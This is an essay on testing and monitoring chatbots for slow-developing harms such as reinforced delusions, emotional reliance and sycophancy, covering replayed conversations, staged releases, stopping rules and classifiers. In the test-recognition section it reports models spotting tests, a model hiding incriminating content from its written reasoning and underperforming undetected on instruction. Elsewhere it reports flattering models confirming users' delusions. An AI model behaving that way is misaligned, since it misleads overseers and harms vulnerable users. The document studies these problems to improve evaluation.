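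Replay results can mislead. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original model behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. But the original chats may also have involved memory or a system prompt that the replay lacked, in which case the test underestimates the danger.

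Replaying an old conversation with a new model also keeps the user's messages fixed, although someone who wrote 300 messages to an agreeable model might have stopped after ten with a more sceptical one. The new model starts in the middle of a conversation it might never have had, and the test ends after a single reply. Testers can learn whether the model would reinforce an existing delusion, but not whether it would have helped to start one.

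Outside evaluators can try a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's private data.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better in a test than in use if the conversation contains signs that it is a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. Formats such as exam-style questions made the traditional tests easy to spot.

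This is a strong argument for replay, but it does not show how recognisable a simulated lonely person is, because none of the traditional tests in the comparison concerned mental health. Preparing real conversations can also add clues that they are part of a test. In DelusionEval, the software that hid names sometimes inserted full names with professional titles into casual chats.

Testers often read the reasoning a model writes before its answer for signs that it recognised the test. This is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than the previous model and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also do badly on a test without being detected when instructed to. A lack of remarks about being tested is now weaker evidence that the model did not recognise the test, though this doesn't mean Astra hides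 anything in ordinary use.

A team with little time can test the model on similar situations in simulated and replayed conversations. If the model does much better with simulated users, the team should not rely on the simulated score until it can explain the gap.

### Short-term signs of later harm

Doctors treat high blood pressure before a heart attack happens because they know it can lead to one. A developer could similarly use a chatbot's replies, or people's first reactions to the chatbot, as early warning signs if it knew which ones came before harm.

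Sycophancy is the best-supported candidate because of the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. A mathematical model from MIT suggests how flattery might also lead to delusion. PPC Land reports that each simulated user began undecided between a true and a false belief and talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users became deluded. The result shows the mechanism is possible, but it can't be used to set a pass mark for a real product because the users were simulated.

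Another possible early sign of dependence is the pattern Kirk and colleagues noticed, in which people like a chatbot less but mind saying goodbye to it more. A developer could look for the start of this pattern after one or two weeks, although nobody has shown that it predicts serious dependence months later.

Measuring a possible warning sign in a model's replies may take a day, but showing that it predicts harm takes months, because researchers have to score several chatbots and then follow the people who use them. They have to do that work between launches.

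A sign can also stop predicting harm once developers train models to do well on it. A model might learn to avoid the open praise that a sycophancy test counts but still agree with everything the user wants to believe. And a plausible sign can suggest the opposite of what is true, as return visits may have done for the GPT-4o update. Moore and colleagues warn against treating a good score on their test as evidence that a model is clinically safe.

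### The dispute over checkpoints

When the testing window is shorter than a month, a study of a month of real use has to start before the final model exists. Testers can give volunteers a checkpoint while training continues. The main study then takes no time from the final window, but the team needs a usable version at least a month earlier and a day or two at the end to repeat tests.

Critics object that evaluators who test an early checkpoint are testing a version nobody will use. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then develops further. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It still gives outside evaluators early checkpoints.

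Whether tests of an earlier checkpoint apply to the final model depends on what testers are measuring. A little more training is unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of chemistry, so if a checkpoint can help with a dangerous procedure, the final model probably can too. How a model talks to users and what it is willing to do can change much faster, as the flattering GPT-4o update and SecureBio's tests of two Astra variants showed. A final model described as "nearly identical" to the tested checkpoint may have much the same abilities but treat a lonely user differently.

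Kirgis and colleagues tested the same OpenAI API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. This shows that a model can behave very differently under the same name. The model was already public, so the result does not prove that checkpoints change as much before launch.

Testing only the final version, as the critics propose, has a similar weakness, because even a perfect test of the launch version would gradually go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation.

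When a harm takes a month to appear, developers who refuse to test on checkpoints usually can't run any test with real users before launch. It would be better to allow checkpoints but require evidence that the checkpoint behaves like the final model. The developer would name the version that volunteers used, list what it changed afterwards and run the same short behaviour tests on both versions. If the final model is noticeably warmer or more flattering, the month-long result no longer applies to it.

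### Experts who can stop a launch

Experienced people can notice problems that no one has a metric for. Clinicians, for example, can read long conversations and judge whether the replies would worsen a vulnerable person's mental health. At ten minutes per conversation, one clinician could read 100 in about two working days.

However, clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases. If half of the replies were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. A single clinician's verdict is therefore an unreliable basis for stopping a launch. Three clinicians could read the same conversations and discuss any they disagree on, but they would still see only the text.

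Testers' judgement has to carry more weight than it did when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Before testing begins, leaders should name the person who can block a model's release, describe what would justify doing so, and require anyone who overrules that person to give written reasons.

The power to block a model is useful even when the release date can't move, because the developer can still choose what to release that day. It could release an older version, as OpenAI was prepared to do with GPT-4o, launch without the memory feature, or keep the new model from users under 18.

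### Fifteen working days

Suppose four testers receive a near-final model 15 working days before launch, which gives them 60 person-days. They already have a replay system, a set of simulated users and 300 volunteers for a trial. Three clinicians are available for two days each.

The team could reasonably test for 11 days, spend two days repeating tests after repairs, and keep the last two for writing up the results and making the release decision.

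| Work | Person-days | What the team does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber misuse and jailbreaks | 18 | Repeats known attacks, then searches for new ones | Attacks that take longer to find |
| Suicide risk in long chats | 9 | Replays long conversations; clinicians judge the worst replies | Effects on real people |
| Reinforced delusions | 8 | Runs 500 simulated conversations and replays real ones | Delusions that build up over months or through stored memories |
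| Emotional reliance | 6 | Tests replies to simulated users; starts a 28-day trial | Whether real users become reliant |
| Sycophancy | 3 | Asks for opinions on bad plans and false beliefs | Slow effects on users' relationships |
| Loss of skills and drift in beliefs | 0 | Nothing | Both harms entirely |
| Repairs | 8 | Repeats the tests that the model failed, and a sample of the others | New faults outside that sample |
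| Report and decision | 8 | Writes up results and answers leaders' questions | None |

Misuse gets the most time, 18 days, because the harm may be irreversible and the search is slow. That is still not much time. Anthropic reports that one outside company spent about 74 hours, or roughly nine working days for one person, attacking Claude Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards alone. Sycophancy gets only three days because it shows in single replies. A team building a different product, such as a companion app for teenagers, could justify dividing the time differently.

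If none of the 500 simulated conversations contains a seriously bad reply, the rule of three puts the true rate below 0.6%. That limit applies only to conversations like the simulated ones.

The volunteer trial takes four weeks, so it can't finish in the 15 working days before launch. It is still worth starting on the first day, because the results will then arrive a week after launch instead of a month after. If none of the 300 volunteers becomes seriously reliant, the rate of serious reliance is probably below 1%. If reliance takes 60 days on average to appear, that upper limit rises to about 2.7%. With an earlier checkpoint, the team could have started the trial two weeks sooner and had the results before the release decision.

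Before launch, the team lists what it has not tested, and the person who approves the release signs the list. For emotional reliance, the team might write that it tested the model's replies but not the model's effect on regular users. It might add that the trial ends seven days after launch, and name the person who will read the results that day and can withdraw the model. For loss of skills, the team would write that nobody tested for it and give the date by which someone will decide whether to. The developer should publish the list in the system card, because readers who see no bad result might otherwise assume that the model passed.

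## Releasing in stages with rules for stopping

In the 15-day plan, the results of the volunteer trial arrive a week after launch, which is too late to protect users if everyone gets the model on launch day. A staged release lets a developer keep its launch date but start with a small group. If the results are bad, the developer can still stop the release before most people get the model.

Software companies already release updates in stages to catch sudden faults, as Microsoft did with Windows 10 and CrowdStrike has done since its 2024 crash. A staged release can catch a slow harm only if each stage lasts at least as long as the harm takes to appear and some people stay on the old version for comparison.

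### Who gets the model first

A developer can ask volunteers in a trial to do a lot, such as fill in weekly questionnaires and give interviews. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These users would probably have complained about the flattery, but they are likely to be enthusiasts, and someone who is losing touch with reality may never sign up. A developer can partly correct for this by recruiting people at higher risk, such as those who already use chatbots for company, with their informed consent and a clinician on call.

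Releasing to a small random share of accounts is an A/B test, with perhaps 1% of accounts on the new version and another 1% on the old one. This avoids self-selection, but a short test can still give a skewed sample. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that short experiments include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't open the product during the test. This skew could make emotional reliance easier to find but exaggerate how common it is.

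Limiting access to vetted organisations suits a model with dangerous abilities, because the developer approves each customer. Such access reveals little about loneliness, since the staff of those organisations use the model for work.

A developer can also give nearly everyone the new version and withhold it from a small random share of users, called a holdout group. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep holdout groups away from all the changes they test to measure the combined long-term effect. A developer that cannot delay its launch can still keep a holdout group. Comparing the two groups will measure harms that develop slowly, but it won't protect the people who already have the new version.

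A public launch makes it awkward to assign people to models at random, because customers who have read about the new model will want it. The developer can instead let anyone select the new model but make it the default for a randomly chosen group. If 80% of that group use the new model and 30% of the others switch to it, the difference in outcomes between the two groups will be about half the real effect, and the trial will need about four times as many people as one where everyone uses their assigned model.

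### Why a few weeks can mislead

Most online experiments last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite. A Facebook experiment on notifications shows how such a short test can mislead. The company sent one group of users only the few notifications it predicted they would find most relevant, and compared that group with users who got the normal number. The group with fewer notifications used Facebook less at first, but over the year-long experiment its use slowly recovered and then passed that of the comparison group. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reproduces the team's explanation that people who were interrupted less often came back more often on their own.

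A two-week test would have favoured the version with more interruptions. Similarly, a less flattering chatbot might lose a short A/B test but win a year-long one. When users disliked OpenAI's safer default model in October 2025, a long comparison could have shown whether their dislike faded.

Facebook also has an example in the other direction. For a random group of users, it switched off some of the rules that pushed down clickbait and ad-filled pages. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active.

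The experts at the workshop mostly agreed that short and long experiments usually point the same way, and that published examples make reversals seem more common than they are because a reversal makes a better story. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

This is good evidence against assuming that every early result will reverse, but weaker evidence that two weeks is enough for a chatbot. Two months is too short to reveal a change like Facebook's, which took up to a year. The experts also said reversals are more likely when the quality of content changes, and flattery is arguably such a change. Most importantly, the Netflix tests compare early business results with later ones, so they don't show whether early business results predict someone's mental health.

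Even an effect that never reverses can look too small in a short test. When a social media platform changes how it ranks posts, the effect on the number of daily visitors takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a two-week test shows just over a quarter of it and a three-month test shows almost 90%.

### How Google measured what users learn

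Long experiments can also mix immediate effects with learned ones. If a search engine shows one group more advertisements, people in that group may click differently because their pages contain more advertisements that day, or because they have learned from months of poor advertisements to look away. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the two effects.

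Google first gave both groups the same version to check that they behaved alike. One group then got the changed version, usually for about three months. Google then gave both groups the same version again, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned during those months.

This method produces no result until the end, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it picked a new set of users from a large pool that normally saw the old version and showed them the changed version for that day only. These users saw the same pages as the long-term group but had no earlier exposure to the change. Comparing the two groups let Google measure the learning as it happened. On smartphones the effect was strong enough that Google cut the number of advertisements by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business.

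A chatbot developer could use the same daily comparison. If people who have used a warm version for three months ask it to make more of their decisions than people who got it that morning, long use has probably changed them. Ending the trial by putting everyone on the same version is riskier, because losing a familiar chatbot can upset people, and the developer might mistake that distress for an effect of using the chatbot. Google measured group averages, which could hide a few severe cases.

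### When longer tests reward the harm

Several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds, which don't rank posts by how likely people are to click on them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that these users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and that the gap lasted for months or years. A company that judged these feeds by time spent would reject them however long the test ran, even if they were better for people.

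Use and wellbeing can move in opposite directions. In an experiment described by Allcott (2020), people assigned to deactivate their Facebook accounts became happier, more satisfied with life and less anxious. The improvements were small, but anyone measuring only daily use would have counted the experiment as a loss.

In the notifications experiment, use eventually rose along with satisfaction, so a company that waited long enough could have made the right choice by measuring use alone. But emotional reliance can itself bring people back, so a developer studying it can't assume that rising use means users are satisfied. At least one measure should therefore come from outside the product, such as how often people see their friends. A rise in return visits should never cancel out a bad result on that measure.

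### When the next version arrives too soon

OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came roughly ten weeks apart. If a harm takes 60 days on average to appear and follows the same exponential pattern as before, 69% of the cases a version will eventually cause will have appeared by the time it is replaced. If the average is 240 days, only 25% will have. The remaining cases appear while people are using the next version, so people may blame that version for them.

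An ordinary holdout group only partly solves this. If OpenAI had kept some people on the original GPT-4o for the whole year, it could have learned whether the five updates together made users more reliant, but not which update was responsible. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in long experiments, because the version everyone else uses keeps changing.

The developer can separate the effects of successive updates by keeping some users on each older version. Suppose everyone starts on version A, version B comes out now and version C comes out in ten weeks. The developer randomly assigns users to three groups. The first stays on A, the second moves to B and stays there, and the third moves to B and then to C. After 20 weeks, comparing the first two groups shows the effect of B, and comparing the last two shows what C added.

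This is expensive because the developer has to keep old models running and fix security problems in all of them. It also leaves the people on A without improvements for 20 weeks. A cheaper approach is to study a trait that lasts from one version to the next, as Kirk and colleagues did when they varied how much a model sought a relationship with its users. Their result doesn't depend on a particular release, so a developer can use it again whenever a new model is warmer than the last.

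Finishing a trial of a version that nobody uses any more can still be useful, because developers often build the next version with much the same training. They also sometimes go back to an old version, as OpenAI did with GG after withdrawing HH.

### Taking a model away from people

Stopping a release can also hurt people. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days and found that people grieved for the model much as they would for a friend. The sample included only people who had posted about the protest, so the study can't show how common such grief was.

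OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move to another model. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it. If that share is of all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it is about 800,000 people.

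Some users built their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This is a sign of attachment, but it is also a safety problem because OpenAI may no longer be able to see or correct what those versions tell people.

Replacing a model with an equally empathetic one may not prevent the distress. Many protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this with 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and 2,100 replies, and found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The test did not include the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o, so the protesters may have been right about that model. They may also have been upset at losing a familiar manner or a history with the chatbot, which scores for single scenarios don't capture.

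These harms are a reason to stop early. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became sadder about saying goodbye with each week of use, so withdrawing a model from 2,000 people after a month should do much less harm than withdrawing it from millions after a year.

How fast a developer should withdraw a model depends on the danger. If the model encourages suicide, the developer should change it the same day, as OpenAI did when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce flattery. If the model slowly makes people more reliant on it, it would be kinder to give them a few weeks' notice and a way to save old conversations. The developer could also randomly choose which users lose the old model first and compare them with those who still have it, to measure how much harm the withdrawal itself does.

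### What the limited releases of 2026 could catch

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was among the best-known staged releases of 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on February 24. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity work only. Its safety policy did not require this limit, which shows that a developer can hold back a valuable model voluntarily.

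*Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Nine weeks is long enough for many cases of a harm that takes 60 days on average to develop. But the people using Mythos Preview were security specialists looking for flaws in code, so Anthropic could learn almost nothing from them about people who talk to a chatbot every night. Anthropic put its tests of user wellbeing in an appendix and called them "less relevant" because so few people would have the model. That was reasonable for Mythos Preview, but the limited release could not stand in for a trial of Fable 5 with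 ordinary users.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra focused on cyberattacks by users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against both. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and then extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The limited stage for the ordinary version was to last only days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

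Releasing a model to vetted users first makes sense for cyber risks. Vetting keeps the model away from attackers, and the head start gives defenders time to repair flaws. The length of this stage should depend on how quickly they can do that. Testing for emotional reliance requires nearly the opposite design, in which ordinary people use the model at home for months.

### A sample stopping rule

The plan below is for a general-purpose chatbot. Its numbers are examples, and a developer would have to replace them with figures for its own product.

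| Stage | Who enters | Length | What the developer measures | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 2,000 people, a quarter of them at higher risk | 4 weeks | Weekly questionnaires, contact with friends, replies in worrying conversations | Clinicians find no reply that encouraged suicide or a delusion |
| Random comparison | 25,000 randomly invited users who agree to take part, split by lot between the old and new versions | 12 weeks | New cases of serious reliance, which an interviewer confirms | The new version passes the count below |
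| General release | Everyone except a holdout group of 100,000 | 12 months | The same cases, plus skills without AI | The developer keeps the model unless the holdout comparison shows harm |

Before the randomized comparison starts, the developer defines serious reliance, for example as a high score on a fixed questionnaire and a clear loss of contact with other people. It also sets a limit on extra harm, here 50 extra cases per 10,000 people.

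Suppose 10,000 people in each group answer the final questionnaire, and 100 of those on the old version have become seriously reliant. The rule for the new version is then:

- With 121 cases or fewer, the release moves on. The 95% confidence interval for the difference rules out 50 extra cases.
- With 122 to 129 cases, the release stays at its current size for four more weeks, and the developer counts again.
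- With 130 cases or more, the release stops. The interval now rules out the possibility that the versions are equally safe.

If the versions are equally safe, this rule has about a 2.5% chance of stopping the release by mistake at the first count. If the new version causes 50 extra cases per 10,000 people, the rule has almost a 90% chance of stopping it. A second count slightly raises both chances.

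For a chatbot with 800 million users, the limit of 50 per 10,000 would mean four million people. The holdout group is therefore much larger. With 100,000 people on each version, the margin of error shrinks from about 28 cases per 10,000 to about nine.

Dangerous replies need a separate rule. Among 2,000 volunteers, one confirmed reply that encouraged suicide is enough to pause the release. In a much larger group, any model will probably produce some bad replies, so one case isn't enough reason to pause. Clinicians could instead judge worrying conversations without knowing which version produced them, and the release could be paused if at least 12 of the first 15 confirmed cases come from the new version. If the versions were equally safe and the groups were the same size, that would happen less than 2% of the time.

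Missing answers should count against moving to the next stage. The plan enrols 12,500 people in each group so that 10,000 can answer at the end. If fewer than 10,000 answer, the stage hasn't passed, because the people who stopped answering may be the ones in most trouble.

The person who decides whether to expand the release should work outside any team with a growth target, and a statistician who doesn't know which group is which should tally the results. The release should stay at its current stage until the decision-maker approves the next one. If it expanded automatically, a late report or a busy week would mean that the model reached more people before anyone had read the results.

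The two trial stages take 16 weeks, longer than the time between GPT-4o's updates. A developer could keep releasing every ten weeks if it tested several versions at once, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but each version would still reach the public about four months after its trial began. Many companies would refuse to wait that long while rivals released their own models.

Such a company could launch to everyone except the holdout group and apply the same counts after 12 weeks. It would meet its release date, but if the new version did cause 50 extra cases per 10,000 people, most of the four million would already have been harmed. Dividing the product would be safer. The company could release the model's better coding and mathematics on the announced day, with the old conversational style and memory settings, and release a warmer personality or a longer memory in the slow stages. The short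 behaviour tests would have to confirm that the new model keeps the old style.

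## Monitoring users and conversations after release

A developer learns from keeping some users on an old version only if someone measures outcomes in both groups. After a general release, the developer has records of far more use than any trial could produce, but it will find only the kinds of problems it looks for.

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It therefore did not see how common disturbing conversations had become, although its leaders had been getting strange emails from users since March. OpenAI now also searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents can get an alert if their child indicates a plan for self-harm.

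Developers can gather evidence on harms that develop slowly from automated searches, summaries of how people use a model, surveys, studies that follow groups of users for months, and reports from users, families and clinicians.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is usually a second language model that checks a conversation for a particular sign, such as a delusion. It can process millions of conversations, including those of people who would never complain or fill in a questionnaire. It also makes mistakes, and when the sign is rare, most of its alarms are false.

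Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.07% of them, or 700 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with 90% *sensitivity* detects 90% of these cases, or 630 people. If it also has 99% *specificity*, it correctly leaves 99% of the other users unflagged but wrongly flags the remaining 1%, or about 10,000 people. Only about 6% of the people it flags would then be real cases.

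| Specificity | Real cases flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

With 800 million weekly users, the classifier in the first row would flag 8.5 million people a week. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each person, the work would require about 35,000 full-time clinicians.

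A developer therefore shouldn't treat a flag as a diagnosis and, for example, close the person's account. Gentler responses do little harm when the flag is wrong. For example, OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions.

False alarms also hide trends. If a new model doubled the number of real cases to 1,400, total flags would rise by only 6%. If instead the classifier's specificity fell from 99% to 98.9%, total flags would rise by 9% with no change in real cases. A developer who watched only the total could miss a real doubling or mistake a small change in how people write for a rise in real cases.

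Clinicians can estimate the share of false alarms by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. They would find about 59 real cases among 1,000 flagged people. Missed cases are much harder to count. In this example, 70 of the 989,000 people the classifier didn't flag are real cases, so clinicians would have to check about 14,000 people to find one missed case.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

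After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and published three estimates in October.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

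The share of messages in the second row also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and had outside clinicians review its definitions. Its guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company then estimated how many users and messages matched each guide. It accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

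The same person can appear in more than one row. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* described millions of people a week as showing emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The last two rows add up to 2.4 million people only if nobody is in both, and the total would be 1.2 million if both rows contain the same people.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its detection method. A method that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users could produce the first estimate even if there were no real cases, and one that missed most cases would make the estimate far too low. OpenAI may have corrected for both errors, but readers can't check whether it did.

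Georgetown Law (2025) asked why OpenAI had chosen these categories and not others, such as substance abuse. It also pointed out that OpenAI had not promised regular updates and had warned that later figures might not be comparable with these. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, objected that the company gave no earlier figures to show whether things had improved. In an opinion article that the Indian news site DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he called for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

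Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, which counts people who showed signs in a particular week rather than everyone who might be vulnerable.

Adler's objection is the most serious for anyone trying to judge a release. OpenAI reported that bad replies had become less common, but a single estimate of distress can't show whether users were doing better or worse. A weekly share also doesn't show how long people stay in distress. The 560,000 could be mostly the same people for months or mostly new people every week, which would be very different problems. OpenAI could distinguish them by publishing how many of the people it counts in one week had shown the same signs a month earlier.

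### What Anthropic found in conversations with Claude

A developer can study conversations without having employees read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this, which uses AI models to read conversations, group similar ones and summarise each group. Staff can then see, for example, that many people are asking for help with a breakup, without seeing what any of them wrote.

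In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for *disempowerment* in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They define disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. Transcripts seldom show a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user.

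A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. A severe rating for the potential for distorted beliefs meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

About one conversation in 1,300 had this severe potential. In one in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, such as in an acute crisis. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), the user appeared to have actually adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of that belief.

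The average across all conversations hid large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. If a developer's customers began using its model more for programming, the overall rate could therefore fall without any improvement for people with relationship problems.

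The 0.076% rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, judging them partly by what Claude wrote, while OpenAI counted people who showed signs of those mental states.

The ratings were also approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a generous test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "severe" passes where a person chose "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that a few such errors could change their rate considerably. The first filter also dropped more than 10% of relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

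Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise continued over several months instead of appearing all at once. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Better models may also have given people fewer basic errors to complain about, which would have increased the share of personal conversations in the rated sample even if they had not become more common overall.

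Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general, even when the user had adopted a distorted belief. Users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings. Developers may therefore be able to use ratings to detect advice that people regret, but conversations in which a user's delusion is growing can still get high ratings.

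The study's main limitation for slow-onset harm is that it examined each conversation separately, so it could miss emotional reliance that becomes visible only across many of them.

### Surveys and groups followed for months

A developer can survey users about things that transcripts leave out, such as when they last had dinner with a friend. If users agree, the developer can compare their answers with how they use the chatbot. OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began this kind of research with MIT in 2024. One researcher described the work to The New York Times as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

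Random surveys are inefficient for studying rare problems. At OpenAI's estimated rates, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include about 15 people with heightened attachment and seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier from the earlier example is too unreliable to judge an individual, but it can help researchers decide whom to invite to a study. A thousand people it flagged would include about 59 real cases, compared with fewer than one among a thousand random users.

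The developer should send the same invitation to flagged and unflagged users, so that receiving one doesn't reveal that the classifier has flagged someone as possibly psychotic. Including unflagged users also gives the developer a comparison group and a chance to find cases the classifier missed.

To find out whether heavy use or loneliness came first, a developer needs a *cohort*, a group of people questioned repeatedly. The developer might ask 5,000 new users about their friendships when they join, and again after three, six and 12 months. If people tend to increase their use before they lose touch with friends, the chatbot may be contributing to their loneliness. If they usually lose touch first, the chatbot is a less likely cause, though it could still make them lonelier.

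Cohort studies can also mislead. A participant's breakup between two questionnaires could explain both heavier use and fewer friends, and people in trouble may stop answering. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 participants (2%) become seriously isolated. If 50 of them drop out and 3,500 participants remain in total, the final questionnaire will show a rate of only 1.4%.

The developer also has to record which versions each person used, because the version may change several times during a year-long cohort study. With this record, the developer can tell whether people's answers changed after a particular update, though controlled trials and holdout groups provide better evidence that the update caused the change.

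### Reports from users, families and clinicians

Reports can reveal a harm that nobody has thought to search for. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports submitted between August 2025 and February 2026 through an online form run by The Human Line Project, a support group. Ninety-five came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners.

Relatives and partners often noticed things that the affected people did not. Loss of insight, or no longer recognising that a belief may be false, was 38 percentage points more common in reports written by others than in reports by the affected people themselves. All four reports of a death by suicide also came from others. A complaint button inside a chatbot would therefore miss many of the worst cases, because only the user sees it.

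In the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most cases began between April and September 2025. That spring, OpenAI had released GPT-4o updates that made the model flatter users, and in April it had extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. The timing is a good reason to investigate those changes, but weak evidence that they caused the harm. The reporting form opened in August 2025, so people with recent problems may have been more likely to find it, and chatbot use was growing. The clinicians who coded the reports also agreed only 71% of the time on how clearly a report described delusions.

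Medical records include a professional's assessment. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read the notes by hand. In 28 cases, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the patient's psychosis.

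Seventeen of these 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients whose chatbot use had been harmless. People in the early stages of psychosis may therefore be at particular risk, though the groups are small. Developers would struggle to learn this from transcripts, which don't include a medical history. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the cases and had set off new symptoms in three previously healthy people.

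Bergson and colleagues found that clinicians had recorded harmful chatbot use for 28 psychiatric patients, or 0.013%, over more than three years. This count leaves out patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots. OpenAI's figure, 0.07%, is the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause. Bergson and colleagues write that the two rates converge, but the rates measure different things, so the comparison provides little support for either.

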